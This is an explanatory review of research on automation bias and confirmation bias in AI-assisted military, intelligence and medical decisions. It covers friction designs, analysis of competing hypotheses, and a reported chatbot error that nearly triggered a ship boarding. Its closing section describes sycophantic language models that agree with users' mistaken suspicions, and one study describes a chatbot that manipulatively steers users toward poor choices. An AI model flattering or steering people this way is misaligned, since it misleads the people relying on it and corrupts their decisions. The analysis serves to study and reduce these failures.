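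The experiment cannot show how much a better interface would reduce bias, because cadets and civilians used the same interface. The gap between the two groups therefore came from differences in the people or their circumstances. The interface made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and both groups might have followed more wrong advice if they had seen it first. To measure the effect of design, researchers need to give similar people different versions of a system.

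The Israeli researchers did vary how much detail the system showed, and the gap between approvals for human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. This suggests that an interface can reduce algorithm aversion in military personnel without retraining them. Judgement would improve only if the extra approvals went to sound recommendations, and the gap would also close if the detail made every recommendation more persuasive, sound or not.

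*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a design change with 72 physicians who had already had AI training. They assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose recommendations contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, as well as a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

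The interface could therefore still help after training. The trial does not show which part of the display helped, because the physicians saw all of it together. The light gave them a reason to look again, but it also gave them new evidence in the form of a second opinion from three other models. A military version would need a similarly separate source of evidence, because a warning light that relied on the same faulty radar track as the original recommendation would turn green despite the error.

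## Interfaces that make the operator stop and reconsider

A warning light or a list of evidence helps only if the operator looks at it and acts on it. Some designers therefore add a step that makes the user think before accepting advice, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

A radar system might wrongly mark a returning patrol aircraft as hostile. The designer could hide that label until the operator has classified the contact from its track and the flight list, then let the operator revise the classification after seeing the label. The label could also appear only after a delay, or only when the operator presses a button. Each of these designs gives the operator a chance to form a view before seeing the machine's. Another design shows the label at once but requires the operator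 to give a reason for accepting it. Because the operator already knows the machine's answer, they may just look for reasons to agree.

### Why explanations often fail

Explanations are a more common remedy and don't force the operator to take an extra step. The system gives its reasons, and the designer expects the operator to notice when the reasons are bad. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

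Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists mammograms with heatmaps marking the areas that led to the AI's suggestion. The maps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. Making explanations shorter or longer does not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues tested 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, and the least informative explanations misled them most when the AI was wrong. Cecil and colleagues tested 1,403 people on hiring decisions and found that complex explanations added to their mental load.

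One reason for these failures, according to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), is that judging every explanation on its merits is tiring. People instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. An explanation they have not studied can still improve that opinion, because a system that gives reasons seems competent.

Explanations sometimes stop people from blindly accepting an AI's answers. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. *Framing an AI with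 Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work, and adds that explanations can also help when the interface forces people to engage with them.

On this account, "hostile because its speed, height and heading match an attack" is a poor explanation for the radar operator, because checking it takes as much work as classifying the contact from scratch. "Hostile because no friendly flight is due from the north" is better, because the operator can check it with a glance at the flight list. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and discouraged them from accepting the wrong ones. A military equivalent would be a link from the label to the original radar return or photograph.

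### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether friction would make people think about explanations they might otherwise skim. They showed pictures of meals to people recruited online, 199 of whom they kept in the analysis. The task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the pictures. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing another.

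Two designs without friction showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three designs added friction by making people answer before they saw the suggestion, with the option to revise afterward, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. A sixth condition had no AI. The results below concern the ingredient people chose to remove.

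| | No AI | Explanation only | Explanation and friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Friction reduced commission errors by a quarter, but people who had it still did much worse on these pictures than people who had no AI. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly. All three came with explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether friction would help with a recommendation without an explanation.

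Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that friction lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A quarter of the pictures came with wrong advice. If c is accuracy on the other three quarters, then for explanations alone 0.56 = 0.75c + 0.25 × 0.08, so c is 0.72. The same calculation for friction gives 0.67. Friction thus raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. With those effects, friction would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 5 / (19 + 5), or about 21 per cent, of the time.

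That threshold is very uncertain, because the five-point loss is within the experiment's margin of error. Even so, friction probably won't raise the average accuracy of a unit whose system is nearly always right. The case for friction there depends on how much worse a mistaken strike is than a missed target, and a commander might accept several missed targets to prevent one mistaken strike.

People somewhat disliked friction, but less than summaries of the experiment often suggest. They rated the designs with friction as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly between designs. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to choosing an interface, as it was with the Navy's DSS-2.

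Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") with people who do not. Friction reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent in the high group. The fall in the low group, from 50 to 37 per cent, was not significant. The researchers warn that friction may mostly help people who already do well. But a significant result in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. Both also became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, rising from 8 to 29 per cent in the high group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the low group.

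### Later tests of each kind of friction

In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that positively influence reliance, but they cite only one study for it and describe the results for all measures together as mixed. Several newer experiments are less encouraging.

Requiring people to answer before seeing the AI's answer failed in a medical test reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, and the others had to give their own before seeing it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they made it deteriorate during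 the test. It was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 52 per cent and the others 65 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The first group's initial answers had not become less accurate, so these participants were abandoning correct judgements after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse. The 96 per cent figure may have led participants to blame themselves for the disagreements, which is a danger of giving operators an outdated reliability figure.

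*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper from Delft University of Technology, distinguishes two forms of automation bias, which helps explain this result. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and defer to the machine anyway. Answering first should reduce the weak form because it makes people look at the evidence, but Schlicker's participants still deferred after looking.

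Other experiments are more favourable to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Romeo and Conti report that in a test by Agudo and colleagues, people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if they saw its assessment before forming their own. Cabitza and colleagues found a trade-off among radiologists and cardiologists. Seeing the AI's advice first improved their accuracy but made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who answered first either clung to their own diagnosis or, if the AI agreed with it, trusted the AI too much later.

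Letting people choose when to see an AI's advice changes which advice they see but does not necessarily improve their decisions. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, a task similar to checking identity cards at a checkpoint. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. When participants had to request its answer, they did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and their overall accuracy did not change. They asked when they were unsure, and then followed the AI more readily than when its answer appeared automatically. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its corrections.

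In another of their experiments, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed. Their final accuracy was 93.2 per cent, not significantly different from that of people who always saw the advice. They rarely gave in to wrong advice, but in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement appeared to prompt them to look again. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly better if they had seen its answer from the start.

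Interfaces that require users to write a response or give a reason have had different results depending on what they ask for. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 72 to 54 per cent. When the same warning required a written reply, people followed 63 per cent, which was not significantly different from either figure. The written reply therefore added no detectable benefit, but the experiment does not prove that it did harm.

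In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before accepting the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although users thought them more helpful. Asking both kinds may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone.

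Requiring operators to justify their decisions can also increase automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that organisations often demand extensive reasons for departing from a system's recommendation. Agreeing then takes less effort than disagreeing, and people gradually stop contesting the output. An interface meant to counter this bias should require at least as much justification for accepting a strike recommendation as for rejecting it.

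A drop in commission errors would not by itself show that any of these designs produces calibrated reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment that tested three interventions: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

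### Questions and grounds for doubt

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools for the strong form of automation bias. The first is the Reflection Machine, which Haselager and colleagues developed for medicine. It prompts users with questions about a recommendation, such as why the system made it and what else could explain the data. The second, from a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, is the defeater, which gives a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the recommendation, while a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion.

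Suppose a system recommends striking a lorry it has classified as a mobile rocket launcher. It gives three reasons: the lorry's outline in a drone image matches a launcher's, rockets came from the same district yesterday, and a phone linked to a rocket crew was recently nearby.

A Reflection Machine might ask the operator which of these grounds matters most. If the operator chooses the outline, the next question could be which other vehicles have a similar outline from above. The operator might then remember that mobile cranes do and that there is a building site two streets away, and request another drone pass. The machine adds no facts, so the outcome depends on what the operator already knows. An operator who has never seen a crane from the air may answer "none" and approve the strike with more confidence than before.

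An undercutting defeater might be that the drone took the image at dusk and nobody has tested the classifier in such light. This weakens one of the three grounds but is not evidence that the lorry is harmless, so the sensible response is to get a better image. A rebutting defeater might be video from 40 minutes earlier that shows the same lorry unloading steel beams. The operator then has to weigh the video against the phone and yesterday's rockets, because a launcher crew could also use a building site as cover.

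Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters work better against automation bias because they contradict the recommendation itself. However, a system can show contrary evidence only if it has some. The Patriot computer that misclassified the Tornado may have had none, but it could have given an undercutting defeater by warning the crew that the battery's IFF codes were missing.

Operators might also defer to the Reflection Machine itself. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller because the machine asks questions instead of stating facts, but a question can still suggest an answer. "Could the crew be about to fire?" pushes the operator towards a strike even though it asserts nothing. Defeaters have a different weakness, which the paper acknowledges. If there are too many, they overload operators, or operators dismiss them as a formality.

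The paper reports no test of either tool on military operators. It bases its argument on the nature of automation bias, and its examples of Reflection Machines come mainly from medicine and public safety. The closest experimental support comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance, but their participants were judging drafts rather than targets.

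### DARPA's work on conversations with AI

An operator who plans a mission by talking to a language model may never receive a discrete recommendation to accept or reject, and a misunderstanding can build up over several exchanges. For example, if an officer asks for the fastest route for a convoy, the model may suggest one without checking that the bridges can carry tanks, while the officer assumes that it has checked.

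DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds work on this problem through a programme known as FACT. The programme's description, *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions*, argues that companies have an incentive to make AI effortless to use, which can lead people to accept its output uncritically. According to a University of Maryland summary, the programme aims to develop software that would record what each side appears to assume and intend, assess the consequences of possible actions, and show the user hidden drawbacks and assumptions, proposing a change of course where appropriate. In the convoy example, the software would interrupt the operator with a warning that nobody had confirmed the bridges' load limits.

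Deciding when to interrupt is the difficult part. Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you* describes a FACT project led by the computer scientist Malihe Alikhani, who notes that people constantly stop one another to clear up confusion and that language models seldom do. *Better Slow than Sorry*, by researchers at Northeastern and two other universities, proposes "positive friction" that encourages users to reflect on their goals and think critically about the system's response, and hypothesises that this would bring the system's goals closer to the user's. The BECAREFUL Project, which lists that paper, has also worked on "accountability modeling", in which researchers add a component to a language model to estimate when it may have misrecorded a request, so that the model can stop and ask for confirmation.

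These descriptions cover aims and methods, but none reports a measured effect on military decisions. Better understanding between user and model would be valuable, but it would not necessarily reduce automation bias. A model can correctly interpret the officer's request for a safe route and still be wrong about a bridge. To measure the bias, researchers would need a model that sometimes gives bad advice, as the chatbot in *AI Watchdog* did.

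### Time pressure and routine clicking

The main objection to friction is that operators in combat lack the time for it. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide cannot wait 30 seconds. But removing the wait can also do harm, because time pressure can make people defer more to the AI. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, people who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion were drawn more strongly towards it, while those who had longer to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect varied with the task.

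Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their tools need some spare time, so they would use them at slower stages, such as planning or reviewing a target before an attack. That is reasonable for a building that an army has watched for a week. For air defence, it would mean questioning the classification rules, such as Patriot's very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, before the battle.

Time pressure sometimes comes from commanders rather than the enemy. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds before approving a target from Lavender, a system that listed potential targets in the Gaza war. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to check the targets, the resulting errors come from misuse of the system, not automation bias. Adding a compulsory question to such a system would change little if analysts still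 had to approve the same number of targets each hour.

The other part of the objection is that operators will learn to click through the prompts without thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, as well as "alert fatigue" among physicians. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that any compulsory reflection can become routine, and suggest varying the questions and following up on what the user has said. There is little evidence on whether this would keep working. Participants in the 2021 experiment answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, and Schlicker's participants classified 40 recordings, whereas an operator may see the same prompt thousands of times.

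The usual reply to both complaints is to apply friction selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggested using it only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, judged partly by the AI's uncertainty. To see the appeal, consider a hypothetical operator who receives 200 recommendations in a shift, ten of them wrong. Friction takes 30 seconds each time and makes the operator 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, as in the 2021 experiment.

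| | Friction on every recommendation | Friction on the 20 most doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations covered | 10 | 4 (assumed) |
| Expected reduction in errors accepted | 1.6 | 0.64 |

Selective friction prevents four times as many errors per minute in this example, and fewer prompts should also reduce routine clicking. But it prevents fewer errors in total, and its per-minute advantage depends entirely on the assumption that the system can pick out doubtful cases. If the system chose 20 cases at random, they would include only one wrong recommendation on average, and selective friction would prevent no more errors per minute than friction on every case.

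*Adjust for Trust* (2025) provides some direct evidence for the selective approach. In its experiment, forcing users to pause when their trust was high reduced overreliance and made their final decisions more accurate. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not make users less likely to reject good advice. Friction therefore seems to work better on people who trust the AI too much. A military system would need a way to estimate trust without repeatedly asking a busy operator for a rating.

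Choosing cases by the machine's uncertainty is riskier, because the system would pause the operator when its confidence was low and let through high-confidence mistakes, such as the kind that brought down the Tornado. Pausing when the operator and the machine disagree leaves their shared errors unchallenged, a weakness that Kokje and colleagues found. Under either rule, operators may also start to treat the lack of a pause as a sign that a recommendation is safe, which would add omission errors to the commission errors that friction is meant to prevent.

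Pauses triggered by the possible consequences of a strike do not depend on the system detecting its own errors. A system could require the operator to review any strike near a hospital or against a target that nobody has observed for a month, however high the classifier's confidence. It could also pause a few high-confidence recommendations at random, so that operators could not read the absence of a prompt as approval. Both rules are easy to build, but neither has the experimental support that *Adjust for Trust* gives to pauses based on trust.

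## Software that argues against the analyst's conclusion

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at a US special operations command reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board it. The analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. A compulsory pause before accepting the chatbot's answer would have helped only if the analyst had spent the pause thinking of another explanation for the evidence. Some designers therefore build software that supplies other explanations or argues against the analyst's preferred one.

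### What is known about the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, cites four people familiar with the episode. Some of them said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

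Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account of the analyst's method. The analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and it reportedly combined open sources with classified signals intelligence to reach its conclusion. The analyst also had AI write this up in the usual format for military intelligence, and the report reached other parts of the armed forces.

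Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's story does not show exactly how the analyst used the AI. The known facts fit several explanations. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, which would be automation bias. Or the analyst may already have suspected a nuclear cargo and asked a leading question, in which case the error began as confirmation bias and the chatbot reinforced it. The analyst may also have checked the answer against other sources that were ambiguous. Choosing between these explanations would require the analyst's questions to the chatbot and a record of what else the analyst read.

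The officers who acted on the report made a different kind of mistake. They trusted a colleague and, as Schuler suggests, a familiar format. They probably didn't know AI was involved, because officials apparently discovered its role only when they examined the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. Marking which claims came from AI and linking each to the original document would help readers, but only after the analyst has reached a conclusion.

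### Scoring explanations by the evidence against them

In a 1989 study by Tolcott, Marvin and Bresnick, Army intelligence analysts showed confirmation bias when choosing what further information to seek about an enemy. They consistently chose items likely to confirm their first hypothesis over items that would have reduced uncertainty more.

Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for countering this habit. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the significant evidence in a matrix, and marks whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst removes items that fit every explanation equally well, because they cannot help to choose between explanations. The analyst then tries to disprove each explanation, and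 the one with the least evidence against it is the most probable. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few items and notes which future observations would change it. The Navy's "Basis for Assessment" panel had a similar layout.

Only contrary evidence counts towards the score, because many facts fit several explanations at once and an analyst who looks for support for one explanation will usually find it.

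Here is an invented matrix for a suspicious cargo ship:

| Evidence | Nuclear components | Equipment for a dairy | Smuggled rifles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest lists vacuum pumps | Consistent | Consistent | Neutral |
| Destination country has a suspected nuclear programme | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Ship's transponder was off for six hours | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
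| Intercepted call mentions "special cargo" | Consistent | Neutral | Consistent |
| Buyer has imported the same pumps for ten years | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Dockers loaded the crates in the open, without guards | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Items in favour** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Items against** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

An analyst who suspects nuclear components can cite four supporting facts. The matrix shows that four facts also support the dairy explanation and that less evidence contradicts it. It also shows that the next thing to investigate is why the transponder was silent, since that is the only evidence against dairy. If the crew had switched it off to avoid attack in a war zone, nothing in the matrix would contradict the dairy explanation.

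The dairy explanation leads by only one item, though, and may not lead at all. If the purchase record and the account of the loading both came from the same shipping agent, they would amount to one piece of evidence, and the two explanations would tie. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, point out that marking the matrix one item at a time discourages analysts from considering such connections. A Patriot crew would have counted the same evidence twice if it had treated the Tornado's silent transponder as separate confirmation of the computer's label.

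Counting items also ignores how strong each one is. Suppose 90 per cent of ships carrying nuclear components switch off their transponders in these waters, compared with 30 per cent of innocent ships. Suppose also that 5 per cent of nuclear cargoes have a long purchase record, compared with 60 per cent of innocent ones. The silent transponder then triples the odds of a nuclear cargo, while the purchase record divides them by 12, yet each counts as one mark in the table. If only one such ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, the odds start at 1 to 999 and fall to about 1 to 4,000 after both items. The silent transponder alone would raise them only to 1 to 333, a probability of about 0.3 per cent. The basic matrix doesn't include the starting odds, so an analyst can fill it in correctly and still neglect the base rate.

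### Whether the method works

Cheikes and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE tested ACH without a computer in 2004, according to Pirolli. All participants showed some confirmation bias, but those who used the method distorted the evidence less than those who did not. The benefit was smaller for experts than for non-experts, although the method is meant for professional analysts.

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) then built a computer version of ACH and tested it on students at the Naval Postgraduate School. Under moderate time pressure, some students worked through two intelligence cases with the software and others used paper matrices. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many explanations they considered, how much evidence they used or how much of it they marked as inconsistent. The software group reported a lower workload, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 5.1.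 Because both groups used ACH, the test could not show whether the method reduced bias.

Later experiments with control groups were less favourable to ACH. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in ACH with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The ACH users' probability judgements were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that, among the 50 analysts in that experiment, those using ACH were less likely to take account of relevant base rates, as the ship example would suggest.

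These studies measured how well people assigned probabilities, which tests confirmation bias only indirectly. Whitesmith (2019) tested it more directly and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) notes that earlier evaluations had used numerical evidence and assumed it was perfectly accurate. Intelligence analysts seldom have such evidence, so ACH might do better or worse in practice.

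One reason for the poor results may be that the analyst still fills in every cell. Someone committed to the nuclear explanation could mark the buyer's ten-year record "neutral", reasoning that the buyer might be a front company. The matrix's tidy score would then rest on a biased judgement. Dhami, Belton and colleagues also cite Chang and Tetlock's warning that such techniques could make analysts overcompensate, for example by replacing overconfidence with underconfidence.

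A program called Cogent criticised the analyst's work. It drew a diagram linking each conclusion to its evidence and assumptions, according to *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, a 2019 paper on the program. Cogent could flag when the analyst had relied only on confirming evidence, chosen the first explanation that seemed good enough, or failed to consider what evidence was missing. The analyst still had to think of the possible answers.

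### Colleagues as critics

Competing explanations can also come from people who already hold them. PARC's collaborative tool, CACHE, let analysts see one another's matrices and alerted them when a colleague used evidence they had not. The researchers tested it with 27 students in groups of three, who investigated the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a mistake in ramming the powder into the gun, a spark from friction, and sabotage by the gun captain.

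The researchers first biased each student by assigning a professional role and controlling the early evidence. By the end, the evidence supported the three causes equally, so an unbiased student should have given each a probability of one third. The researchers could therefore measure bias without knowing what had caused the explosion.

Members of three groups started with the same belief, members of three others started with different beliefs, and members of the last three worked alone. The mixed groups ended up less biased than the like-minded ones but did not differ significantly from people working alone. Pirolli concludes that collaboration can reduce or worsen confirmation bias, depending on the members' initial beliefs, and that the effort of collaborating in CACHE may have cancelled out the benefits of collaboration. With only three groups in each condition, the experiment could easily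 have missed a difference. Pirolli also infers that CACHE reduced bias among solitary users and mixed groups, but everyone used CACHE, so there was no comparison group without it.

CACHE's scoring may have weakened the method. It gave each cell a value from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent), multiplied this by the weight of the evidence and added up the results. Supporting evidence therefore raised an explanation's score, contrary to Heuer's rule. If every item in the ship example had equal weight, and "consistent" and "inconsistent" counted as +1 and −1, the dairy would score 3 and nuclear components 2. Two more intercepted calls about a "special cargo" would raise nuclear components to 4, above the dairy, whereas under Heuer's rule the extra calls would change nothing.

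*Countering Positive Confirmation Biases in Command Teams* (Chia, 2005) describes a command-post experiment in Singapore in October 2004 that also tried to use disagreement within a team. The 48 officers, mostly majors, worked in teams of four. They played battalion commanders in an armoured brigade whose commander had just died. A map of 64 squares showed some enemy tanks, and the briefing encouraged the officers to believe there were no others. They had one drone flight left, which could photograph ten squares, to help them decide whether to attack or withdraw. Each officer drew up a plan before the team agreed on one.

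Chia scored a plan +10 if it devoted the whole flight to the known tanks and −10 if it devoted the whole flight to looking for unseen ones. The average individual score was 3.78, which Chia takes as evidence of confirmation bias. Scores averaged above 6 when the tanks were near and just above 2 when they were far. Chia used distance as a stand-in for stress, but a commander also has good reason to keep watching tanks that are close, so some of what Chia counts as bias may have been sensible caution.

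During discussions, some teams saw a display of where their members' plans overlapped and differed, some saw the plans merged without the differences, and others saw neither. Chia reports that the displays' effect depended on how near the tanks were, but only at p < .25, which is too weak to establish this. The published table gives F as 9.30, which would be very strong evidence, but this seems to be a mean square in the wrong column. Dividing it by the error mean square of 6.29 gives F = 1.48 and p = .24, which matches Chia's text.

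In the pilot runs, showing differences led teams to discuss only the squares they disagreed about and often to neglect the reasons for their shared choices. If all four officers had made the same mistake, the display would have drawn their attention away from it. Chia observes that a team with no dissenting view would need an intelligent system to generate alternative hypotheses, which language models can now attempt.

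### The 2026 experiment on cyber-intelligence

A 2026 dissertation on AI in military cyber-intelligence provides more favourable evidence for challenging people's conclusions. Its experiment had 156 participants and compared a control condition with three interventions: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and aids for reasoning about probability. The tasks covered signals, imagery and open-source intelligence, and the evidence varied in how ambiguous it was.

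Accuracy differed significantly between the conditions (F(3, 144) = 10.94, p < .001). Adversarial questioning raised accuracy the most, by 13 percentage points over the control. This is a very large effect for an attempt to reduce bias (Cohen's d = 1.30). The advantage of adversarial questioning was greatest when the evidence was highly ambiguous.

The published statistics also allow a rough estimate of the other interventions' effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 39 people. With groups that size, an F value of 10.94 is barely large enough for two of the four averages to differ by 1.3 standard deviations, so the other two must lie about midway between them. Alternative scenarios and probability aids would then each have raised accuracy by six or seven points. This estimate assumes that the F value and the 1.3 figure use the same measure of spread.

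As with friction, a gain in overall accuracy does not by itself show that automation bias fell. The effect is also unusually large, so an armed force should repeat the experiment with its own analysts before relying on the result.

The dissertation also describes 50 exercises in which one team mounted attacks and another tried to detect them. Analysts alone detected 46 per cent, AI alone 39 per cent, and the two together 71 per cent. If each had missed attacks independently of the other, and a detection by either had counted, the expected combined rate would have been about 67 per cent. The slightly higher actual rate suggests that people and the AI tended to miss different attacks. That is useful in a critic, because one that misses the same things as the analyst will seldom object when it should.

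A separate computer simulation of 100 scenarios examined what happens after an analyst makes a mistake. Escalation correlated more strongly with the rate at which biased conclusions spread through an organisation (r = .60) than with the AI's accuracy. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but in the Chinese ship example, the false report caused a crisis because it spread through the military faster than anyone checked it.

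### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can suggest explanations that nobody has considered, a task Cogent left to the analyst. For the invented ship, it could propose that the pumps were for a dairy and search for the buyer's import history. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models discover hypotheses, covers analytic techniques including ACH. Another technique it covers is to assume that a different outcome has occurred and work backwards to how it could have happened.

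*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using language models as devil's advocates against the explanations that other AI systems give for their output. The more obvious use, translating technical explanations into readable prose, could make a bad recommendation more persuasive, as the standard format seems to have done for the ship report.

Unlike a Reflection Machine, which only asks questions, a devil's advocate also makes claims, so it can give the analyst new information but can also invent it. A model instructed to object will do so even when the analyst is right, and it can argue a weak case as fluently as a strong one. Analysts who treat its objections as evidence will reject good intelligence. Those who notice that it always objects may stop reading its objections, as people ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

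The alternative is a neutral model that lists the evidence for and against the conclusion in two columns. Its output is more informative than a one-sided argument, because the analyst can see from a nearly empty column that one side has little support. But a model that always fills both columns would make a question look open when nearly all the evidence is on one side. Requiring the model to cite a source for every item and allowing it to answer "none found" would help.

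There is more evidence about ordinary help from language models than about either of these roles. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tests whether a model's input reduces people's overconfidence or adds to it. The input made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. An analyst with such a tool could be right more often and still cause more harm when wrong, because a commander is more likely to ready a boarding party on a confident report than on a tentative one. A model designed to object might reduce confidence instead, but a trial would have to measure confidence as well as accuracy to find out.

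The best evidence for a model that challenges the analyst comes from related experiments. The dissertation's participants benefited most from adversarial questioning, and Ghosh and colleagues found that questions about hidden assumptions reduced overreliance on an AI's writing plans. Both results favour questions over counter-arguments. For the ship, asking "What would we expect to see if this cargo were civilian?" may be safer than presenting a confident paragraph about dairies, because the question sends the analyst back to the evidence.

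### Models that agree with the user

Unlike a devil's advocate, a language model often agrees with its user even when the user is wrong. This tendency, called sycophancy, can arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

Sycophancy makes an analyst's confirmation bias look like independent support. Suppose the analyst asks, "Could these pumps be for uranium enrichment?" A sycophantic model follows the suggestion in the question and explains how they could be. The analyst mistakes this for a second opinion and becomes more confident in the original suspicion without having learned anything about the cargo. Whether this happened with the Chinese ship is unknown, because the analyst's questions are not public.

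A more capable model is not necessarily safer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysis that fails through poor technique from analysis that someone steers, knowingly or not, towards a desired result. Sycophancy is the second kind of failure. Better technique does not remove it, and may only make the argument for the user's mistaken belief harder to fault.

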